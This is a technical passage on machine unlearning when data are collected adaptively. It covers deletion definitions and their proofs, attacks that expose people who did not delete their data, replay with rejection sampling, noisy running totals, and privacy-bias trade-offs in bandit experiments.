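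### A reference that never saw the record

Chourasia and Shah also stop using retraining as the reference. Their definition compares the released model with the output of a procedure that starts from the original database with the target record already replaced. Neither the record nor any request it influenced can affect that output. They measure the gap with the *Rényi divergence* of order $q > 1$,

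$$R_q(P \,\|\, Q) = \frac{1}{q-1}\,\ln\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q}\!\left[\left(\frac{P(z)}{Q(z)}\right)^{q}\right],$$

which is zero if the two distributions are the same. A larger $q$ gives more weight to outcomes that are much more probable under $P$ than under $Q$, and as $q$ goes to infinity the divergence becomes the logarithm of the largest such ratio.

A system meets the definition with $(q, \varepsilon)$ if, for every requester and every step $i$, there is a procedure $\pi$ such that for every starting database $D_0$,

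$$R_q\big(\text{model released at step } i \;\big\|\; \pi(D_0 \text{ with the target replaced})\big) \le \varepsilon.$$

The procedure may depend on the requester's strategy. A system that always returns the same untrained model meets the definition with $\varepsilon = 0$, although that model looks nothing like a retrained one. The system that publishes sums does badly, with $\varepsilon$ at least $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, because a single reference distribution can't give 2 and −2 each a probability above one half.

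The main theorem shows how adaptive requests add to the cost. Suppose the system meets the definition with $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{dd}}$ when people fix their requests in advance, and every model it releases is differentially private in the remaining records with a Rényi divergence of at most $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{dp}}$. Against a requester who has seen $p$ releases, Chourasia and Shah give the bound

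$$\varepsilon = \varepsilon_{\mathrm{dd}} + p\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{dp}}.$$

With $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{dd}} = 0.01$, $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{dp}} = 0.1$ and 20 releases, the total is 2.01. Perfect deletion would reduce this only to 2.00, because nearly all of it comes from what the requests can reveal.

Another theorem limits an observer's *advantage*, the rate of correct alarms minus the rate of false ones, to the smaller of $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ and a second expression that depends on $q$. When $\varepsilon$ is 2.01, neither expression rules out any possible advantage. Reducing $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{dp}}$ to 0.001 lowers $\varepsilon$ to 0.03 and the limit to about 0.24, but makes the bound on the model's extra training error a hundred times as large.

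The sum $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{dd}} + p\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{dp}}$ is valid only under a condition that the theorem omits. Suppose every record in a system is 0 or 1, and the first output is a fair coin toss between 0 and 1, independent of the data. Whenever someone replaces a record that holds a 1, the system flips its previous output. If the requests are fixed in advance, every output is a fair coin toss whatever the data, so $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{dd}}$ and $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{dp}}$ are both zero and the theorem gives a total of zero.

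Suppose a requester looks at the first output, writes it into a spare record that held 0, and then replaces that record with 0 again. The second replacement flips the output to 0 if the first output was 1, and nothing changes if it was 0, so the output is now 0 either way. When Alice deletes her record next, the output becomes the value her record held.

The proof wrongly applies the bound for fixed requests to requests that carry information about earlier outputs. The sum is correct if the bound on deletion holds whatever those outputs were. A system that retrains from scratch with fresh random bits meets this condition with $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{dd}} = 0$.

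Hiding the deleted record also requires some privacy for the remaining records. Suppose one test on the first model can distinguish two databases that differ in one record, with an advantage above $\delta$, and another test can do the same for models released after a deletion. A requester can run the first test and rewrite the rest of the database according to the result. An observer who runs the second test on the final model then learns about the deleted record with an advantage above $\delta^2$. Chourasia and Shah conclude that $\varepsilon$ can't be below $\delta^4/2$, which is 0.33 for $\delta = 0.9$ but only 0.03 for $\delta = 0.5$. Like a design rule, their requester uses one output to decide what the dataset will contain.

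### Deleting with noisy gradient descent

Chourasia and Shah's own method adds noise throughout training. Gradient descent improves a model by repeatedly moving its parameters $w$ in the direction that reduces the training error $L_D(w)$ fastest. The noisy version takes steps of the form

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla L_D(w) + \sqrt{2\eta}\;\xi,$$

where $\eta$ sets the step size and $\xi$ is fresh Gaussian noise. To delete a record, the company replaces it in the database and runs more steps from the current model, which gradually erase the old record.

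For convex losses that meet some smoothness conditions, the deletion bound for fixed requests needs

$$4\kappa\,\ln\frac{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{dp}}}{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{dd}}}$$

steps, where $\kappa$ measures how unevenly the training error can curve. With $\kappa = 10$, $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{dp}} = 1$ and $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{dd}} = 0.01$, that is 185 steps. A second formula gives the number of steps that keep the model accurate, which for a single deletion here is 157, so 185 are enough for both. Training from scratch on 100,000 records, with 100 parameters and $q = 2$, takes 654 steps. Deletion therefore costs a little over a quarter as much as retraining. There is a similar guarantee for non-convex losses, but the number of steps grows in proportion to the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for a large neural network.

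The method restarts from the previous model, so the gap in the proof affects it too. The possible damage is limited because the extra steps never use the deleted record, so any information they carry over about it comes from the previous model, which is itself private.

### When nature writes half of the record

Since each request can replace a record with one that depends on earlier outputs, the same framework can describe a laboratory. The database starts with a blank record for every planned experiment. The laboratory publishes a summary of its results, the design rule uses the summary to pick $x$, and the laboratory replaces the next blank record with $(x, y)$.

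A requester writes the whole record, while a laboratory chooses only $x$ and measures $y$. In the median example, the requester could copy the target value into other records. A design rule can copy a result only into its later choices of $x$, but it may do so very precisely. If a laboratory always sets the next dose equal to the last reading, the record of doses contains every reading except the latest.

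Later results also carry information about a deleted one for an innocent reason, which is that both depend on $\theta$. We can separate the two kinds of information by holding $\theta$ fixed. Given $\theta$ and $x$, nature draws $y$ without regard to the deleted result, so the design rule and nature together act as one randomised requester. Let $a$ and $a'$ be two values the deleted result might have had, $o_1, \dots, o_p$ the summaries that guided later choices, and $S$ the surviving experiments and results. Then

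$$P(o, S \mid a, \theta) = \prod_{j=1}^{p} P(o_j \mid \text{record so far, with } a)\;\prod_t \pi_t(x_t \mid o)\;\prod_t p(y_t \mid x_t, \theta),$$

where each choice $x_t$ uses only the summaries published before it. Changing $a$ to $a'$ alters only the first product. If each summary is differentially private with parameter $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{dp}}$ (and $\delta = 0$), that product changes by a factor of at most $e^{p\varepsilon_{\mathrm{dp}}}$. Averaging over the summaries gives

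$$P(S \mid a, \theta) \le e^{p\varepsilon_{\mathrm{dp}}}\, P(S \mid a', \theta) \quad \text{for every } \theta.$$

Computing a new posterior from $S$ after the deletion reveals nothing further about $a$, so the bound has no $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{dd}}$ term. Unlike the max-information bound, this bound doesn't require independent records.

An observer who doesn't know $\theta$ has to average over it, and $a$ and $a'$ make different values of $\theta$ plausible. For that observer the bound becomes

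$$\frac{P(a \mid S)}{P(a' \mid S)} \le e^{p\varepsilon_{\mathrm{dp}}} \times \big(\text{the odds from taking the surviving results at face value}\big).$$

In Alice's case, suppose the laboratory uses the randomised rule and publishes only its choice. B is three times as probable after a report of 1 as after a report of 0, so the first factor is 3. B's success is also more probable if Alice reported 1 (0.64 against 0.46), because her report and the success are both more likely when $\theta = 1$, so the second factor is 1.39. A reader who starts from even odds ends up 81% sure that she reported 1, compared with 58% if her report had played no part in the choice. Private summaries can reduce only the factor of 3. The factor of 1.39 would remain even if B had been chosen without her report.

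### Bulletin boards and repeated releases

In *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, Cohen and colleagues object that Chourasia and Shah's definition forbids ordinary, useful systems, such as exact sums and bulletin boards. Suppose a requester deletes Alice's message from a bulletin board, then deletes Bob's if Alice's mentioned Bob and Charlie's if it didn't. The reference procedure has no access to Alice's message, so it can't determine whether Bob's or Charlie's should be missing.

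Chourasia and Shah could reply that the board does leak information in this case, since anyone who knows the requester's habits can learn from the gap whom Alice mentioned. But the board's owner can't control how readers react to a message, which is a good reason to allow such effects, as deletion-as-control does. A laboratory has less excuse for them because it wrote the design rule.

The second objection is that the definition applies to each release separately. Cohen and colleagues describe a system that first publishes a random string of bits. When somebody deletes a record, the system flips the bits of that string wherever the record has a 1, and publishes the result. Each release alone is random, but comparing the two reveals the record. This attack uses a release from before the deletion, so it is outside the threat Chourasia and Shah set out to stop.

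A similar problem can arise when an observer uses only later releases. Suppose a system publishes its whole database once, and each later release is a single bit that matches a certain spare record 55% of the time. A requester copies Alice's bit from the first release into the spare record, and Alice then deletes hers. With $q = 2$, each later release meets the definition with $\varepsilon \approx 0.01$. For that value, Chourasia and Shah's theorem limits an observer's advantage to 0.14, however many later releases they see. Yet the more common bit among 1,000 later releases is almost certainly Alice's. The theorem's proof assumes that information about her record can reach later models only through the first model after her deletion, but here it also reaches them through the spare record.

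### Exposing people who deleted nothing

A deletion can also harm people whose data remains. Cianfarani and Cohen imagine a company that lets the public query a model and request deletions before it publishes the final version. Bob queries the model, finds nothing about himself, and doesn't request a deletion. The company then processes everyone else's requests, and the final model outputs his personal information. Chourasia and Shah's definition is not designed to protect Bob, because its reference procedure can use all the data except the target record.

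Cohen and colleagues give an example with a median. A dataset holds ten 0s, twelve 1s and one value in between, which is either 1/4 or 3/4. With 23 values, the median is the twelfth, a 1. If the owner of one of the 1s asks for deletion, 22 values remain. The system takes the lower of the two middle values as the median, so it now publishes the eleventh, which is the in-between value and belongs to someone who made no request.

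An exact median always reveals somebody's value, so the leak could come from the median rather than the deletion. The main theorem therefore uses a task that an algorithm can perform privately once. The dataset contains private records and some blank markers. A fixed list of $n$ questions of the form "how many records have this property?" is divided into batches, and the number of markers determines which batch the algorithm has to answer approximately. A single batch is small enough for noise to hide the individual records.

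An attacker who controls the markers can delete them one group at a time. Any algorithm that keeps performing the task, including one that retrains perfectly, then has to answer one batch of questions after another. Dwork and Yekhanin showed in 2008 how to reconstruct almost all the records from accurate enough answers to all $n$ questions. For example, with a million questions in 100 batches and 30 markers in each group, 3,000 deletions would produce all the answers.

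In general, the number of markers only has to grow without limit as $n$ grows, however slowly. That result uses a loose form of privacy for the single batch. With stricter parameters, the number of markers must grow faster than $\ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$.

Few real datasets contain records whose only function is to select the next question, so the theorem bears more on the retraining standard than on typical models. An experiment with k-means clustering is closer to practice. Suppose the points 1, 2, 6, 8 and 14 form two groups, with centres at 3 and 11. An attacker who owns the point at 14 deletes it. After retraining, 6 joins 8 in the right group, and the centres are 1.5 and 7. If the attacker knows that the left group shrank from three points to two, they can calculate the point that left it as $3 \times 3 - 2 \times 1.5 = 6$. Cohen and colleagues show that an attacker can often work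 out the group sizes from the centres. In their simulations, this attack recovered other people's points several times.

### Protecting the people who stay

Cohen and colleagues call a system *undeleted-safe* if someone with only its first output and the deleted records' values could convincingly imitate all its later outputs. The deletions then reveal nothing more about the people whose records remain. In the stricter versions, an attacker can choose whose records to delete based on earlier outputs. A weaker version also gives the imitator some explicitly stated information about the data.

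Exact sums are undeleted-safe, because anyone can subtract the deleted values from the first sum, but the median is not. The definition protects only the people who stay, as a noisy sum shows. The system adds noise once, publishes the total, and subtracts each deleted value exactly. If the published total falls from 203.4 to 196.4 when Alice leaves, everyone can tell that her number was 7. The original noise still hides each person who stays, and the error doesn't grow with the number of deletions. Protecting the people who leave as well would require an error that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of deletions.

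The paper accepts this exposure on the grounds that Alice should be free to delete her data even when she knows that doing so is risky. Likelihood removal is undeleted-safe when the system publishes the full posterior, because the new posterior can be computed from the old one and the deleted datum.

Kaplan, Kohen and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms*, require protection for both groups. They treat retraining as a consistency requirement. If two histories leave the same surviving data from some point on, the answers from that point on must have the same joint distribution. They also require privacy, which means that including or omitting one update, either an addition or a deletion, must barely change the joint distribution of all the outputs. Adding Alice's record and later deleting it counts as two updates, so the privacy bound for her whole history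 is weaker.

For sums, an existing method meets both requirements. It divides the timeline into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more rounds and draws noise once for each block. Each answer includes the noise of the few blocks that together cover the rounds so far. Over 1,024 rounds, an answer contains at most 11 noise terms, and the total privacy loss is at most 22 times that of a single term. Adding fresh noise of the same size to each of the 1,024 answers could raise the loss to 1,024 times that of a single term.

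Some tasks allow both only with larger error. A private algorithm for counting distinct values can keep its error small on easy sequences by tracking how often values have appeared and disappeared. A consistent algorithm can't do this, because its answer must depend only on the surviving data. Kaplan and colleagues prove that the error of a private and consistent algorithm over $T$ rounds must be at least of order $T^{1/4}$, even if nobody deletes anything.

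A laboratory that met both requirements would still keep B's result after Alice's deletion, because the consistency requirement, like retraining, takes the surviving data as given. Only the privacy requirement limits what the choice of B reveals about her report, and the laboratory has to add the noise before choosing.

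## Limiting or undoing a datum's influence on later choices

A laboratory can limit a datum's influence by adding noise before it chooses later experiments, or undo that influence afterward by replaying its choices without the datum. Adding noise makes every project a little less efficient, even if no one requests a deletion. Replaying takes little work until someone requests a deletion, but it may then require new experiments.

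### How fast noisy choices lose their protection

Let $a$ and $a'$ be two values the deleted result might have had. Suppose that switching from one to the other changes the probability of each later choice by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, whatever else the record contains. Let $S$ be a series of $T$ later experiments with their results, and write $D^{a}_{t-1}$ for the record before choice $t$ if the deleted result was $a$. As in the earlier bound for private summaries, the probabilities of the results cancel for fixed $\theta$, which leaves

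$$\frac{P(S \mid a, \theta)}{P(S \mid a', \theta)} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_t(x_t \mid D^{a}_{t-1})}{\pi_t(x_t \mid D^{a'}_{t-1})} \le e^{T\varepsilon},$$

because each factor is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$.

The randomised A/B/C rule has a factor of 3 per choice (0.75 against 0.25), or $\varepsilon \approx 1.1$. The bound grows to 243 if Alice's report guides five such choices, and to 59,049 if it guides ten. To keep the total at 3 over ten choices, the laboratory would have to keep the probability of B between 47.3% and 52.7% each time, which is close to a coin toss. A deterministic rule has no finite bound.

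The bound describes the worst case, in which every choice is evidence for the same value. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 100 choices between two options, it allows the odds to change by a factor of about 22,000, but a typical record multiplies the odds in favour of the true value by less than 2.

The laboratory can avoid the growth with $T$ by randomising only once. Suppose it makes a noisy copy of Alice's report that is correct with probability 0.75, discards the original and bases every later choice on the copy. Any number of choices can then change the odds on her report by a factor of at most 3, even if they reveal the copy completely. But if the copy is wrong, it misleads the laboratory in every later choice.

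### What privacy costs in performance

*Vanilla Policy Optimization Is Both Optimal and Differentially Private* (2026) applies the same principle to contextual bandits, in which the algorithm sees some information about each user before it chooses an option. Its algorithm divides the users into separate batches and fits a noisy model to each batch once. Each user's data enter only one fit, so the privacy loss doesn't build up over later rounds. The algorithm keeps a near-optimal bound on *regret*, the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best option.

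A simpler approach is to pick an option at random some of the time and the best-looking option otherwise. With two options and random picks half the time, this gives the probabilities 0.75 and 0.25 from the A/B/C example. Lowering the factor from 3 to 1.1 would require picking at random 95% of the time.

Some random picks are useful even without a privacy requirement, because they show whether a neglected option is better than it looks. *A Privacy Budgeting Framework for Online Experimentation* (2026) uses the same random picks for exploration and privacy. If privacy requires no more randomness than good exploration does, regret grows at the same rate as without privacy. But the need for exploration falls as data accumulate, so the privacy guarantee weakens over time, and a stricter guarantee can increase regret.

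In some problems, privacy rules out good performance. *Online Allocation with Differential Privacy* (2026) gives the example of a system that has to respond to each request as it arrives, where only one of several options earns a reward and the request determines which one. With two options and a privacy factor of 3, the system can be right at most 75% of the time on average, so it loses at least a quarter of the possible reward, however long it runs. A laboratory usually avoids this problem because it chooses an experiment before anyone knows the result. A hospital that chooses a treatment to suit each patient may still face it if the hospital wants to hide the patient's condition from people who see the treatment.

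### Privacy as a remedy for bias

Private choices also reduce the bias in averages from adaptively collected data. Neel and Roth (2018), in *Mitigating Bias in Adaptive Data Gathering via Differential Privacy*, prove that if the whole sequence of choices is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private in the results, the expected average for an arm with mean $\mu$ differs from $\mu$ by at most

$$(e^{\varepsilon} - 1 + T\delta)\,\mu.$$

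An arm's average is a weighted sum of its results, and each result has weight $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of draws from that arm. The average is biased because a result can affect later choices, and therefore its own weight. If the choices are private, learning one result changes its expected weight by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ (plus the small $\delta$ term). Since the weights add up to one, these changes can't move the expected average by much more than that.

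In one experiment, Neel and Roth compared ordinary UCB with a private version at $\varepsilon = 0.05$, using 20 arms and 500 rounds. The average size of the bias fell from 0.0698 to 0.00176, but the private algorithm learned almost nothing from the rewards. Its published formula gives rarely tried arms a bonus in the thousands, while the rewards are between 0 and 1, so the noise and how often each arm had been drawn determined almost every choice.

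In a second experiment, with five arms and 100,000 rounds, the private version had regret comparable to ordinary UCB's and less bias (0.0015 instead of 0.011). However, $\varepsilon$ was 400, which gives no meaningful privacy guarantee. Ignoring constant factors, the theory allows near-optimal regret at this size with an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.055, so the constants matter. Noise can reduce bias, but neither experiment achieved both useful privacy and good performance.

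Neel and Roth also correct hypothesis tests. They ran a bandit algorithm for 500 rounds, then tested whether a coefficient of the most-chosen arm differed from zero. The true coefficient was zero, but the test gave a false positive in 76% of 1,000 runs instead of the intended 5%. Their correction uses the max-information bound, which requires independent inputs. The rows of the table of all possible results are independent for a given $\theta$, so Neel and Roth make the choices private with respect to that table instead of the record. With $\varepsilon = 1/\sqrt{T}$ and an allowance of 0.01 for cases in which the bound fails, the significance threshold drops from 0.05 to about 0.005.

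### Replaying the choices

If the laboratory added no noise, or too little, it can still replay its choices after a deletion request. Let $q(x)$ be the probability with which the rule picked experiment $x$ when it had the datum, and $p(x)$ the probability without it. Starting with the first choice that the datum could have affected, the laboratory does the following:

1. It keeps the experiment it actually ran with probability $\min(1, p(x)/q(x))$.
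2. If it rejects that experiment, it draws a replacement with probability proportional to the excess of $p$ over $q$, counting only experiments for which $p$ is larger, and runs it.
3. After a rejection, it redoes everything that came later. Otherwise it moves on to the next choice.

After Alice reports 1, the randomised rule chooses B and C with probabilities $q = (0.75, 0.25)$. Without her report, the probabilities are $p = (0.5, 0.5)$. To undo the report's influence, the laboratory always keeps C if it ran C, but if it ran B, it keeps B with probability $\tfrac23$ and otherwise runs C. It therefore keeps the original experiment with probability $0.75 \times \tfrac23 + 0.25 = 0.75$.

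To see that the final choice has the right distribution, let $R$ be the overall probability of rejection. Because $p$ and $q$ both add up to one, $R$ equals the total excess of $p$ over $q$. The probability of ending with experiment $x$ is therefore

$$q(x)\min\!\Big(1, \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\Big) + R\cdot\frac{\max(0,\, p(x)-q(x))}{R} = \min(p(x), q(x)) + \max(0,\, p(x)-q(x)) = p(x).$$

The laboratory can keep the result along with the experiment, because the result depends only on $x$ and $\theta$, not on why the laboratory ran $x$. The same argument applies at each choice, so the final record has the same distribution as the counterfactual record. Likelihood removal is then correct even for a reader who knows the rule. If the replay keeps B and its success, that reader's probability that $\theta = 1$ is 0.636, provided that Alice's decision to ask for deletion didn't depend on her report.

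Replaying soon requires many new experiments. If Alice's report guided ten choices in this way, all ten survive only 5.6% of the time, and the laboratory keeps fewer than three on average before the first rejection. The simplest valid procedure is to redo every experiment after that rejection. The laboratory can instead keep comparing each later experiment in the old record with the choice probabilities under the new record, and reuse the result if the experiment survives. In this example, it would then keep 7.5 of the ten on average. It would keep fewer if a replacement result sent later choices in a different direction.

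Some experiments should not be redone. In the ECMO trial, replaying the eight assignments that followed the second infant's death, as if that outcome had never entered the urn, would keep all eight with probability 11/15 (73%). In the other 27% of cases, the doctors would have to give conventional care to a new infant whose risk of dying they put at 80% or more.

### Shortcuts that leak

If a laboratory drops rejected experiments without running replacements, its record can still reveal information about what Alice reported. Suppose a report of 0 leaves B and C equally likely, while a report of 1 raises the probability of B to 0.75. The replay never rejects an experiment after a report of 0, but after a report of 1 it rejects B in a quarter of all cases. A record that is one experiment short therefore proves that Alice reported 1. Under the symmetric rule, a missing experiment is equally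 likely after either report, but a surviving experiment is still evidence, because B survives with probability 0.5 after a report of 1 and 0.25 after a report of 0.

Even a complete replay protects only the final record. Anyone who watches the laboratory replace B with C after Alice's request can infer that her report had favoured B, so the laboratory has to hide the old record and the dates of the new experiments.

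The laboratory also has to calculate $q$ before it erases the datum, or store the probabilities from the start. If it can't calculate them, it can save the random numbers the rule used and rerun the rule with the same numbers but without the datum. For example, suppose that with the datum the rule picks B when a random number is below 0.75, and without the datum it picks B when the number is below 0.5. If the rule originally picked B, the laboratory keeps B only if the number is below 0.5, which again happens two-thirds of the time.

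The same method could work for a language model if the laboratory has kept the exact version, settings and random seed. For the protein project, the laboratory would run GPT-5 again without one first-round measurement, then measure any mixtures that were not in the original second batch. But a small change in a language model's input can change much of its output, so this would probably reject more experiments than a replay that used the probabilities.

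Adding noise in advance reduces the work of replaying. If each option's probability with the datum is always within a factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ of its probability without it, the chance of rejection at each choice is at most $(e^{\varepsilon}-1)/(e^{\varepsilon}+1)$, or about 5% for $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

### Keeping noisy totals in model training

*From Adaptive Query Release to Machine Unlearning* (Ullah and Arora, 2023) combines noise and replay to delete data from models trained step by step. It starts with gradient descent, where each step moves the model against the average of the data's gradients at its current position. Suppose the model is a single number $w$, the data are 2, 4 and 9, and the loss for a point $z$ is $\tfrac12(w-z)^2$, which has gradient $w - z$. With a step size of one half, the first step takes $w$ from 0 to 2.5, or to 1.5 without the 9.

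Correcting that first step is easy because the gradients of the points 2 and 4 at the starting position haven't changed. At the second step, both gradients are different because the model has moved to a different position. The gradient of the point 2 was 0.5 at the old position and is −0.5 at the new one, so that point now pushes the model up instead of down. Subtracting the deleted point's gradients can't fix this, because the deleted point also affected the position at which the other points' gradients were computed.

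The method works with training algorithms that go through the data once and add each point's contribution to a running total. It groups the points into nested blocks, as in the private sums described earlier, and adds Gaussian noise once to each block's total. The training algorithm uses only these noisy totals. With a million points, each point affects about 20 of them.

Before training, the method shuffles the data. When someone deletes a point, the last point takes its place, and the method checks the affected blocks from the smallest to the largest. Let $u$ be a block's old true total, $u'$ the new one and $r$ the noisy total used in training. The method keeps $r$ with probability

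$$\min\!\Big(1, \frac{\text{density of } r \text{ with mean } u'}{\text{density of } r \text{ with mean } u}\Big).$$

(The published pseudocode inverts this ratio by mistake.) If every noisy total passes, the later models would have been the same without the deleted point, so the gradients computed from them are still valid. At the first failure, the method replaces $r$ with its reflection, $u + u' - r$, and retrains from the next point.

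Suppose the true total changes from 0 to 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 2. A noisy total of 1.5 always passes the check because it is closer to 1 than to 0. A noisy total of −1 passes 69% of the time and otherwise changes to 2. Averaged over the noise, the check fails about 20% of the time. With a standard deviation of 20, it fails only 2% of the time, but the model learns from noisier totals.

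The parameter $\rho$ controls this trade-off. It limits how much replacing one data point can change the probability of any outcome, and an algorithm that meets the limit is *$\rho$-TV-stable*. Up to logarithmic factors, a deletion costs a fraction $\rho$ of full retraining on average. For smooth convex problems with $n$ data points and $d$ parameters, the model's extra error on new data is of order

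$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n} + \frac{\sqrt d}{n\rho}.$$

With a million points, 100 parameters and $\rho = 0.01$, both terms are 0.001. If we ignore constants and logarithms, deletion with 1% of the computation needed for retraining therefore doubles the error bound.

The method matches retraining exactly, but the system has to store the data, the noisy totals and the intermediate models. Ullah and Arora also assume that deletion requests don't depend on the algorithm's outputs. The saved noise is hidden randomness, so their guarantee doesn't cover requesters who have learned something about it.

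### When users respond to earlier choices

In ordinary training, deleting a point doesn't change the points after it. *Exact Unlearning in Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2026) extends the method to a system whose choices affect the data it later collects. For example, a shop recommends products to each user in turn and learns from what they buy. If a user asks for deletion, the method replaces them with a dummy user, who might do nothing, and checks the noisy totals in the same way. If every total passes the check, later users would have seen the same recommendations, so their data can stay.

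If a total fails, the method reruns the later users' episodes. The algorithm gets each user's response to the new recommendations from the environment, and the paper counts this as computation. A simulator can provide those responses, but a real shop would have to show last year's customers different products and somehow get the reactions they would have had at the time. New customers could take their place if all customers come from the same population, as the paper assumes, but the shop would still have to collect their data. A laboratory has the same problem when it has to run C.

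The chance of a rerun is at most $\rho\sqrt{2\log_2 T}$ over $T$ episodes. With $S$ states, $A$ possible actions and $H$ steps per episode, the regret is at most of order

$$H^2\sqrt{SAT} + H^3S^2A + \frac{H^{2.5}S^2A}{\rho},$$

again leaving out logarithms. Nguyen-Tang and Arora prove that no $\rho$-TV-stable algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of $H\sqrt{SAT} + HSA/\rho$.

With one state, one step, ten actions and a million episodes, $\rho$ can be about 0.003 without raising the order of the regret. A deletion then triggers a rerun at most 2% of the time. The method's storage grows in proportion to the number of episodes, and the results cover only problems small enough to list every state and action in a table.

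Stability doesn't keep data secret before a deletion. An algorithm that prints its entire dataset in one run out of a hundred can be 0.01-TV-stable. If it printed the dataset, the deletion procedure would correct the output, but people could already have read it.

Other work on sequential systems has more modest aims. *Online Learning and Unlearning* (2025) adds noise to online gradient descent so that the outputs after a deletion approximately match those of a system that never had the data. The more a deleted point affected later outputs, the more noise the method needs and the higher the regret. *Trajectory Unlearning on LLM-based Agents* (2026) sets out to make an agent forget a particular sequence of actions, such as one that an attacker planted, while keeping its ability to do the task. This changes the agent's later behavior, but not the record it has already collected.

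### Reweighting instead of rerunning

An analyst with many records can weight them unequally instead of running new experiments. Suppose 10,000 laboratories received a report of 1 and used the randomised rule, so that about 7,500 ran B and 2,500 ran C. Giving each record the weight $p/q$, which is 2/3 for B and 2 for C, makes each group count as about 5,000, the number expected without the reports. Weighted averages over the records then estimate what the laboratories would have found had they not received the reports.

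Like inverse propensity weighting, this fails for deterministic rules. It also does nothing for a laboratory with a single record, because multiplying that record's likelihood by 2/3 for every value of $\theta$ leaves the posterior unchanged.

Over a series of choices, the weights multiply and become very uneven. After 10 choices guided by the same report, 10,000 weighted records are worth only about 560 unweighted ones, and after 20, about 32.

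Someone can infer the deleted reports from the weights, as they can from stored choice probabilities. An analyst could publish only the weighted averages, but would have to calculate the weights before erasing the reports.

### Deletion from a fixed set of bandit data

*Unlearning Offline Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a simpler problem, in which a system picks the best arm from past results and collects no new data. The system scores each arm by its average result minus a penalty, which is larger for arms with fewer results, and picks the arm with the highest score. Someone then deletes $k$ of the $n$ results for one arm.

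The system can handle a deletion in two ways. With *rollback*, it recalculates the arm's average and penalty from the remaining results. This matches retraining exactly and requires only the stored counts and averages. With the *Gaussian mechanism*, it keeps the old score and adds noise to hide the effect of the deleted results. This can lead to a better choice of arm because the score still reflects those results.

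If the number of results for each arm is fixed in advance, the expected gap between the best arm's mean and that of the chosen arm is at most of order

$$\underbrace{\sqrt{\frac{\ln(Nm)}{n}} + \frac{k\gamma}{n}}_{\text{noise}} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \underbrace{\sqrt{\frac{\ln(Nm)}{n-k}}}_{\text{rollback}},$$

or of order $\sqrt{\ln(Nm)/N_*}$ if that is larger. Here $N$ is the total number of results, $m$ the number of arms, $N_*$ the minimum number of results for the best arm, and $\gamma = \sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}/\varepsilon$. Ye and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order $e^{-\varepsilon}/\sqrt{n-k}$ for any method. They have similar bounds for data in which a fixed random policy picked the arms.

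Their algorithm adds noise if the deleted results belong to the currently chosen arm and $\gamma$ is below a threshold. Otherwise it uses rollback. In simulations where people deleted results from the best arm, the gap was 35–77% smaller than with noise alone for larger datasets, and 4–23% smaller than with rollback alone for smaller ones.

The algorithm adds noise instead of rolling back only when the privacy guarantee is too weak to be useful. For 3,000 results spread evenly over five arms, as in the simulations, with 80 deletions from one arm and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, it adds noise only if $\varepsilon$ is above 15. That allows probabilities to differ by a factor of more than three million. Also, the standard proof for this amount of noise covers only $\varepsilon$ below 1.

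Rollback is enough here because Ye and colleagues assume that earlier results did not affect how often each arm was tried, and that people's decisions to delete do not depend on the rewards. If a bandit algorithm had collected the data, the number of results for each arm would still reflect the deleted results. The second assumption fails when patients withdraw because a treatment failed, which is the case that worries the FDA.

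### Comparing the options

| Approach | What to store | What to rerun | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy choices | Nothing extra | Nothing | For fixed $\theta$, the datum changes the later record's probability by a factor of at most $e^{T\varepsilon}$ |
| Replay with rejection | The record, with choice probabilities or random numbers | Rejected experiments and, in the simple version, all later ones | The counterfactual record's distribution |
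| Noisy totals | All data, totals and models | Occasionally, everything after a failed check | The same distribution as a run without the datum |
| Reweighting | Choice probabilities | Nothing | Correct averages over many records, if every needed experiment had some chance |
| Rollback | Counts and averages | Nothing | An exact match with retraining on the surviving data |

Only noise protects a datum before anyone asks for its deletion. The other approaches can leave exact data in the store.

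A laboratory that relies on noise can satisfy deletion-as-control without acting on deletion requests. But for models that change over time, the proof by Cohen and colleagues requires both the internal state and the outputs to be differentially private throughout. The laboratory therefore can't keep exact results or totals for a later replay. If it does keep them, it has to act on every request.
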